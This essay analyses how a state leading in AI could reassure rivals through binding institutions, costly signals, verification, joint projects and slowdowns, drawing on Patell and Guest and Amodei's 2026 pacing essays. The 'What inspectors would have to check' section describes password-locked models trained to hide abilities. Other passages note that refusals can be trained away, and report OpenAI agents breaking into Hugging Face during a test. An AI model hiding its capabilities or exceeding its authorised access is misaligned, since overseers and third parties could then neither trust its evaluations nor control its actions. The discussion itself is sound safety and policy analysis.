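In 1945 the United States had the atomic bomb, the only large economy undamaged by the war, and troops across much of Western Europe. The governments there could hardly have resisted American demands, yet most of them wanted closer ties. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) attributed this to the limits the United States placed on its own power. In his account, the winner of a major war can dominate the other states, withdraw and leave them to settle their own disputes, or give up some of its freedom of action in return for an order they will accept.

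The United States mostly did the last of these. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. Ikenberry used the term "binding" for such arrangements, which gave weaker countries regular ways to influence American decisions and made it harder for Washington to turn on them or walk away.

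The winner of a war is strongest just after it ends, so it has reason to trade some of its freedom for rules that will still favour it once the others have recovered. The weaker states get some protection against domination and abandonment. Ikenberry compared the result to a constitution, under which the losers of an election accept defeat because the winners cannot take everything. He thought democracies could bind themselves more firmly than other states, partly because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their governments.

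Ikenberry developed this argument by comparing the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, and then tested it against the 1990s. By then the Soviet threat was gone, and the United States was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. Yet NATO survived, and Germany and Japan did not arm against the United States.

### The builder can leave

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) doubted that institutions had restrained the United States. He argued that an institution controlled by a strong state binds only the weaker members, while one that the strong state doesn't control has no power to bind strong states. In his view, America's allies felt safe because they did not think the United States wanted to conquer them.

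Glaser (2019) agrees, and adds that binding fails when weak states need it most. The damage to its reputation may deter a state from breaking an agreement when little is at stake, but with a great deal at stake, the gain may be far larger than the damage, and it also comes sooner. Glaser points to Britain and France after the Second World War, which could have tried to control West Germany through a purely European institution. They did not trust such an institution to restrain West Germany once it had recovered and rearmed, so they asked for American power instead.

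In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange between Jervis, Nau and Schweller, Jervis accepted that institutions cannot stop a great power at the moment of decision. But he argued that they may already have changed what it wants and what it can do. Germany, for example, has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status decades ago. Schweller replied that Jervis's argument was hard to disprove, and suggested a test. If institutions shape their members, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the leading state declines.

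Recent American conduct does badly on that test. In January 2025 President-elect Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to get Greenland from Denmark, a founding member of NATO. A year later he ordered the country out of 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). Romero and Patrick, in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (2026), warn against treating this as a simple rejection of international cooperation, because the record varies a lot between institutions. The threat to Denmark matters more than the withdrawals, because binding was supposed to protect weaker members from the strongest one.

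Even if binding works, it mainly reassures countries inside the institutions. Glaser points out that the Soviet Union was never a member of NATO, and that China is now a target of America's alliances in Asia. The kind of binding Ikenberry describes may help the United States reassure its allies about American AI, but it would do much less to reassure the governments most likely to attack.

### Promising before the power arrives

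Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure those governments. Diplomats can say that the country means no harm, but an aggressive government would say the same. Patell and Guest therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that reveal intentions or change incentives because they require some sacrifice.

They identify two reasons why such signals are unusually hard to send when one side may gain a decisive advantage.

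The power-shift problem is that a penalty for breaking a promise must still deter a state after it has become dominant. A loss that would hurt the United States today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated them would no longer need their cooperation.

The type-shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. A president who sincerely promises restraint can lose the next election, and one who stays in office may want more as more comes within reach. No leader has ever held this much power, so a rival has no past behavior from which to judge how a leader would use it.

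### Four kinds of cost

Patell and Guest use a classification of costly signals by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would embarrass it if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on training AI to respect other countries' sovereignty |
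| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The yearly upkeep of such a programme |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a neutral country |

The appendices to their paper contain a simple model, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over state B. If A never exploits the advantage, both sides get 0. If A is aggressive and exploits it, A gains 50 and B loses 100. If A is restrained, it gains nothing from exploiting the advantage. B can attack before the advantage arrives, in which case each side loses 20. The table shows what an aggressive A gets if it loses 60 by sending its signal.

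| Kind of cost | A exploits its advantage | A keeps its promise | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 | Keeps its promise |
| Sunk cost | 50 − 60 = −10 | −60 | Exploits |
| Instalment cost | 50 − 60 = −10 | −60 | Exploits |
| Reducible cost | 50 − 60 = −10 | 0 | Keeps its promise |

Tying hands and reducible costs work here because the penalty for exploiting is larger than the gain of 50, and A can avoid it by keeping its word. Sunk and instalment costs cannot change A's choice, because A incurs them whether or not it exploits, so exploiting still leaves it 50 better off.

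A sunk cost does not show B that A is restrained, because an aggressive state has more to gain from calming its rival. Suppose B attacks unless A pays. A restrained A would pay up to 20, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it also keeps the chance to gain 50. B therefore learns nothing from a payment of 10, since either kind of state would make it. A payment of 40 would suggest that A is aggressive, because only an aggressive state would find it worthwhile. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

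Even tying hands does not normally reveal A's intentions, because both kinds of state make the promise and keep it. B therefore has to rely on the penalty for breaking it.

The exception is an aggressive A that is afraid to leave its advantage unused. Suppose it expects to lose 30 by doing so, because B will catch up and become dangerous. A penalty of 60 is then too small, since A gets −10 by breaking its promise and −30 by keeping it. If the penalty is above 70, A does better to refuse the promise and fight at once, for −20. The refusal reveals A's intentions, but A also starts the war that the promise was meant to prevent.

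In the same example, if AI made domination worth 500 instead of 50, a penalty of 60 would hardly matter. Intentions can also change. B loses 20 by attacking and 100 if A exploits its advantage, so B should wait only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is at most 20 per cent. Suppose A's restrained government has a 6 per cent chance each year of being replaced by one that would ignore the penalty. The chance that this has happened is 17 per cent after three years and 22 per cent after four. B could therefore wait if it expected to catch up within three years, but not if it expected to be behind for ten.

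### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. They think there would still be some reason to keep the promise, because ruling the world as a tyrant has drawbacks compared with outgrowing everyone else, but that this reason is too weak to make the promise believable by itself.

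They therefore suggest combining several modest measures. Regular talks would let American officials renew their assurances as governments changed, and find out whether others believed them. The president could appoint people whose careers show respect for other countries' sovereignty. AI companies could write that principle into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave.

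Congress could also take more control over the use of force. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking first. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report within 48 hours and, unless Congress approves, to stop after 60 days, but an AI-enabled strike might be over long before then. A new law would help only if it covered such strikes. A 2014 bill would have applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week, so a short strike carried out by machines could have fallen outside it on both counts. The rules on covert action have similar gaps, since a president can restrict some reports to eight congressional leaders.

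Such reforms could backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly tightened its rules for weapons designed by AI, rivals might conclude that it was about to acquire such weapons.

### Making aggression impossible

A state that made itself unable to exploit its advantage would not need to face a large penalty for doing so. Patell and Guest describe several ways a state might try this, and other ways to impose a penalty that nobody could easily cancel. All of these proposals are speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept the more drastic ones today.

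The United States could build AI systems that lack the skills to design a devastating weapon, or that have the skills but refuse to use them. Developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will refuse. Users keep finding ways around refusals, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. The American government could obtain the weights, so China would have little reason to trust a refusal. Leaving out the skills is also difficult, because an AI that is good at science in general will produce discoveries that armies can use.

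A limit would also have to carry over to the next generation of AI. Delaney suggests that each system should block successors that lack the limit. This might work, but Patell and Guest warn that it could also make a bad limit permanent and stop people from correcting an AI that had gone wrong. Special hardware might enforce limits more reliably than training does. One design would build the checks into the equipment that runs AI, but in 2025 the researchers developing it thought the work could take several years.

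The United States could also place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until both sides have done what they promised. Chips suit this purpose better than money because they can stay abroad indefinitely while their owner keeps using them, whereas a state that deposits money can attack once it gets the money back.

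Patell and Guest see two main weaknesses. The chips would have to be worth more to an aggressive government than domination, which it might value enormously. A dominant state might also seize the chips back during its attack, though it would have to strike two places at once. In practice, chips also go out of date in a few years, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones and could quietly stop. The United States would also have to trust the host not to steal the AI models running on them.

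Drexler's active shields are weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons, but these stop officers from firing without permission and do not restrain the government itself. An active shield would have to detect an attack by itself. Its owner might feed it false evidence of an attack to make it fire first, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep it locked. A simpler rule would be more reliable, such as having a missile disable itself if it crosses a certain border, because this depends only on the missile's location. Rivals would still have to check that the owner had not removed the locks or kept many ordinary weapons.

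Even if the 100,000 orbiting interceptors that Pimpale proposes only ever fired at missiles that others had launched, they could still help an aggressor. If the United States attacked first with other weapons, the interceptors could shoot down the missiles launched in retaliation.

The United States could also agree to automatic penalties, such as a switch that would cut power to its most important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments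 to enforce it.

A physical switch would avoid that problem, but an enemy might fake evidence of a first strike to cripple American forces. The United States would want a way to override the switch, because a false alarm could otherwise be a disaster, but it could also use the override to escape the penalty. It might also build new data centres without a switch, although this would take time and a rival might notice.

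### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest think it would be hard to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to exploit it, though a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. But real governments will not know whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is close to having one, or what an American president would do with it, so partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war.

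In the numerical example, B attacks if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that A will gain an advantage and exploit it. If A is sure to gain one, B will wait only if it believes A is at least 80 per cent likely to show restraint. But if B sees only a one-in-four chance that A will gain one, it should wait even if it thinks A is 80 per cent likely to exploit it.

B also has less reason to attack if it doubts that an attack would work. Suppose B would still lose 20 by attacking, but the attack had only a 50 per cent chance of stopping A. B would then attack only if it saw more than a 40 per cent chance of exploitation. Since A has only a one-in-four chance of gaining an advantage, the chance of exploitation is at most 25 per cent, so B should wait even if it is sure A would be aggressive.

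This is the paper's most useful result, because it gives a government a goal well short of a perfect guarantee. Its weakness is that the uncertainty may not last. If American AI visibly began to improve itself, the one-in-four chance could rise to near certainty within months, and the earlier assurances would no longer be enough. The United States would then have to accept much tighter limits just when it seemed to have the most to gain from breaking them.

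Patell and Guest argue that the United States would benefit from binding itself, since a war with a major power would do it great harm even if it won. Some Americans would object to any concession to an adversary, but Patell and Guest are more worried that a state known to be able to bind itself will face demands to do so on other matters. A promise not to threaten China's survival is reasonable, but Beijing might ask for much more.

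### Sharing the gains

A leader could also give its rivals a stake in its success. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became a substantial fraction of the world economy. Governments could similarly promise each other money, medicines, cheap energy or access to the best AI.

Sharing would give a rival more to lose by attacking. If A promises B benefits worth 30 as long as they stay at peace, B should wait unless it sees more than about a 38 per cent chance of exploitation, up from 20 per cent. But if the 30 comes out of A's own gains, A can now get 80 by breaking its promise, 50 from domination and 30 from keeping what it would have shared, so the penalty has to rise from 50 to 80. Sharing therefore gives the rival less reason to attack but the leader more reason to break its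 promise, unless the leader shares things it loses little by giving away, such as the design of a new drug.

The form of the benefit also matters, because the United States can immediately cut off countries that use an American AI over the internet. Countries that are given the model itself can keep using it whatever happens, but they can also use it for weapons. A rival afraid of domination would want the model. Money would do little to reassure that rival, because a dominant power could always take it back.

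### Preserving a balance

Giving rivals the model, or the chips to build their own, comes close to preserving a balance of capability, a policy under which the leader would deliberately avoid getting too far ahead. The two sides would not have to be equal, as long as neither could disarm the other. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed deterring rivals by sabotage, also discusses keeping a balance. The researchers who proposed the special hardware described above think it could enforce a balance by limiting what a leader's chips may do.

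The Washington treaty preserved a balance between navies by measuring them in tons of battleships. AI has no measure as good. Governments could agree on a ratio of chips, but software also matters. At the recent rate of improvement, a country whose software was a year ahead could do about four times as much with the same number of chips. The country behind would need about four times as many chips to compensate, and the ratio would have to change whenever the software gap did. The leader could share its methods instead, which would be simpler but would mean giving away its most valuable secrets.

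A balance also leaves several states with very powerful AI. They could still race, make mistakes, or fear a sudden breakthrough by another. Drexler rejected a balance in 1986 for this reason, but if arsenals grew more slowly than he imagined, states would have more time to restore a lost balance.

### What inspectors would have to check

Most of these arrangements depend on verification. According to Patell and Guest, who draw on recent research, a government would need to be confident that the AI systems it knows about have no forbidden abilities or inclinations, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about.

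Large secret projects are probably easier to find than small ones. The biggest data centres are conspicuous, and inspectors could count the best chips as they leave the few factories that make them, then check a random sample. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for forbidden work. If a check always reveals how a chip has been used, inspectors who examine 300 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. If the country uses only 100, they would need to examine about 30,000 for the same chance.

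Chips do not yet keep records that inspectors could trust. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later show inspectors how it had trained the model, and the inspectors could repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing, but repeating the training exposes secrets, so both sides would need a secure place to do it.

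In a 2025 report, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification that could back one another up. They include security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. The researchers concluded that governments could eventually use these layers to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI work. But many of the technologies did not exist yet, or nobody had tested them against a determined cheat.

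Inspecting declared chips cannot reveal what a country is doing with smuggled ones. Any rule based on the amount of computing power also becomes less effective over time. If software keeps improving at its recent pace, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 6,000 in two years, and would be much easier to hide.

Establishing what an AI cannot or will not do is harder still. A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill, because the testers prompted it badly, or because its developer trained it to hide the skill. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that showed certain abilities only when someone entered a password. A little extra training on good examples often brought out the hidden abilities. But inspectors could use this method only if they could retrain the other side's model, which few governments would allow for their best military system. The developer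 could also change the model after the inspectors had left.

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar conflict between openness and security in 1946, since inspectors looking for bomb plants would also have found targets for attack. Cryptographic methods that did not exist then may allow AI inspectors to confirm some facts without learning others. People will probably remain an important source of information, like the defector who revealed the scale of the Soviet germ programme.

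### One project for everyone

Governments that built advanced AI together would see much of the work for themselves. The most ambitious plans borrow an idea from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, that an international authority should do the dangerous work itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, so they would still have to look for secret projects.

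Intelsat, an international body that ran communications satellites, is a gentler model. The United States was far ahead in satellites when it helped to found Intelsat in 1964, and an American company began with 61 per cent of the ownership and votes. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40 per cent of the votes. The Americans gave up control gradually, in return for a worldwide network that they wanted anyway. But their safety didn't depend on what they gave up, since Intelsat carried telephone calls and television, and the United States kept its own military satellites and rockets.

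The country hosting a joint AI project could seize it. The members could reduce that risk by spreading the data centres among themselves and dividing the key to the model, so that no member could start it alone. The table shows the effect of different rules in a project with five equal members.

| Members needed to run the model | Smallest group that can take it over | Smallest group that can block it |
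|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Any rule that makes a takeover harder also makes the project easier to block. If all five members must agree, any one of them can stop the others from using the AI, even in an emergency. If three are enough, three members can turn it against the other two, much like the conspirators in Bostrom's example. The divided key would protect the model only while it was locked, because a host with physical access to the chips might be able to copy it once it was running.

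No voting rule protects countries that are not members. A project that built superintelligence while everyone else obeyed a ban on trying would have a decisive advantage over the whole world. It would be a singleton, or close to one, and its officials might become more powerful than the governments that appointed them. Non-member countries would have the same reasons to fear it that China has to fear an American project.

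Making the body weak would not solve the problem. A member it could not defeat could leave with what it had learned and build its own AI, as Baruch feared a country would do after seizing an atomic plant, but a body able to defeat its strongest member could defeat anyone. The members might compromise by restricting the project to certain kinds of work, publishing its safety research, and keeping their own ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. This would protect the nuclear powers more than other countries. A country without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil or Indonesia, would depend on its vote or, if it had none, on the members continuing to disagree.

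## Can a leader slow down without losing its lead?

A leader that cannot make a believable promise or find a partner it trusts can still give up part of its advantage by slowing down. It keeps everything it has built but lets its rivals close some of the gap.

### What a lead can pay for

If the nearest rival is *m* months behind and keeps up its pace, it draws level once the leader has delayed its own work by a total of *m* months, whether the leader stops or only slows. A leader with a six-month lead loses it in six months if it stops. If it drops to half speed, it loses the lead in a year, and by then its work is also six months behind schedule.

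The rival's pace may change, however. If the leader works at *s* times its old speed and the rival at *r* times the same speed, the lead lasts *m*/(*r* − *s*) months. The delay the leader gains is

(1 − *s*) × *m*/(*r* − *s*).

The table shows the results for a six-month lead when the leader drops to half speed.

| Rival's speed | Months until the rival draws level | Months of delay gained |
|---|---|---|
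| 1.25 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.5 | Never | No limit |

A rival might speed up because it has copied the leader's methods or because AI has begun to do its research. It might slow down because it has agreed to, or because it cannot get enough chips. A rival that depends on copying may also slow down because the leader is producing less to copy.

A leader that is six months ahead loses its lead if it delays by the full six months. To stay two months ahead, it can delay by only four.

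A delay can sometimes protect a lead. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, but there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will steal its best model and catch up at once. Its lead is then three months on average. If it spent six weeks improving its security and cut the chance of theft to a third, it would have a two-thirds chance of keeping a lead of four and a half months, again an average of three months. If the same delay cut the chance of theft any further, its average lead would be longer than if it had not waited.

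### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates of the American lead range from about three months to a year. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the strongest model anyone could download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, a research group, found a longer gap in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026).

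These figures differ partly because Raschka used scores that combine many kinds of test, while Epoch looked only at cybersecurity, and at downloadable models from any country. A developer can also train a model to do well on popular tests, which makes it look closer to the leaders than it is in practical use. Neither comparison covers unreleased models, so the actual gap between American and Chinese laboratories could be larger or smaller.

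A month is not a fixed amount of progress either, since it covers more ground when AI research speeds up.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions whether a single number can describe a lead. Like Ding, he points out that the country with the best model may not be the one that uses AI most widely. He would ask whether a particular advantage works outside the laboratory, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will outlast the next model release. The answers affect how much of its lead a country can give up. Losing two months of a lead on a general test may not matter, but going two months without a defence against a new kind of cyberattack could be disastrous.

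### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had long thought that slowing AI down made little sense, because earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind.

The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

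He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

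Amodei also argued, as Bauschard reports, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks that if those projects got ahead, they would take risks that American companies avoid, and China might be able to dominate democracies militarily.

He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but by his own figures, the lead rarely allows a delay of more than a year. If the leader has a six-month lead and slows to half speed, it can delay for one year only if China slows to three-quarters of its old pace or less, and for two years only if China slows to five-eighths or less.

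Amodei's plan includes measures to slow China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. These measures might lengthen the lead, but they also give Beijing reason to think the slowdown is meant to keep China behind.

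### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but announced that Anthropic had taken some steps to slow its own work. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models, some of them to alignment.

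As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Unlike the 14-day wait, this pause does not stop the company from using a finished model for research. It may even lengthen the company's lead, since rivals cannot train their own models on the answers of a model they cannot use.

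The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The waiting periods have a larger effect, as long as they apply the whole time that AI is taking over AI research.

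| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from wide ranges. The last row also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

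If China did nothing similar and kept its pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up all of a three-month lead and more than half of a six-month one. The six-week pretraining delay would use up almost none of the lead by comparison, but it would also gain almost no time. If a rival keeps its pace, a leader gives up a month of its lead for every month it gains. The six weeks are therefore useful mainly for the work that Anthropic does in them.

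### Critics on both sides

President Trump's White House opposed the September essay, and Leavy (2026) sided with the president in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A reasonable argument for this view is that if the lead is only three months, and nobody can measure it to within a few months, even a short delay might put China ahead without Washington noticing. Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, so he and these critics differ mainly over how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

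But anyone who holds that no delay is ever safe has to give up Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead provides time for safety work, because the leader gets that time only by slowing down.

Other critics think Amodei's wish to stay ahead undermines his call for caution. He believes Anthropic can start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices, and that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safer practices, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Mowshowitz accepts, though, that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

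Bauschard objects that Amodei is inconsistent, because he fears AI may escape human control but assumes, when he discusses China, that AI will obey whichever government owns it. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China fear that its chance to act is running out, which is the usual motive for preventive war. A slowdown that let China catch up would ease that fear, but Amodei wants to keep China from catching up.

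Lifland disagrees about how much time safety requires. He expects that learning how to make superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

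A pause in research is a better signal than a sunk cost such as money already spent, because it reduces the advantage that the rival fears. China could still suspect that the United States had paused in public and continued in secret, so the signal's credibility would depend on how well China could verify the pause.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that a slowdown might be sincere but would also help the leading companies strategically. Both points are good reasons for outside inspection, but they do not show that slowing down would be a mistake, since a policy can serve both a company and the public.

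### One company's pause and a country's

When one company pauses, its domestic competitors may carry on. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and six months ahead of China, and it stops for six months while the others continue. OpenAI catches up after two months and is four months ahead of Anthropic by the end of the pause. The best American model is then two months behind where it would have been without the pause, and the American lead over China has fallen from six months to four.

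The pause has therefore hurt Anthropic much more than it has hurt the United States, and the world has gained two months instead of six. In a summary of one AI pause proposal, Fudan University gives a similar reason for requiring laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification.

Companies have other reasons to want their rivals to slow down with them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face break-in. After an earlier temporary slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the American government to support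 an international effort to pace AI. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics answered that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Each company could stop its own work, but it could not make the others follow. An agreement among competitors to slow down may break competition law, while a government can bind all the companies in its territory at once.

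OpenAI offered a different solution in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If OpenAI kept this promise in the example, Anthropic could slow down by up to six months without losing first place, because China would be its nearest competitor. The combined project would also hold more power than either company does now, and it might use OpenAI's help to go faster.

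OpenAI still had the charter on its website when it reorganised its business in October 2025, but the promise has had little visible effect. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify, and it has gone on competing with Anthropic. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). He promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic had, but did not offer to stop competing or to help.

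### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet again by November.

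The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese State Council's calls the same thing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese text therefore does not commit Beijing to talks about superintelligence in particular.

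Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing afterwards called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the new dialogue was under way.

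In September, neither government promised to slow down, limit its computing power or admit inspectors. A channel for incidents could still be useful. If AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the governments could use it to explain what had happened before either took the attack for an act of war.

Chinese officials have objected to American efforts to stay ahead. Stan reports that the commerce ministry condemned Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

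Some Chinese engineers give much the same reason as American companies for continuing to build AI, which is that other companies would go ahead without them. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read post making this argument by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu keeps building AI even though he expects it to surpass his own work within a year or so. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

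Other Chinese scientists have called for limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. If such a rule slowed both countries equally, the United States could delay for as long as it liked and keep its lead, but China would have to accept staying behind for as long as the rule lasted. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 in return for an American promise not to fortify the western Pacific. Amodei's plan would instead tighten the controls on chips, so Beijing would need some other reason to agree.
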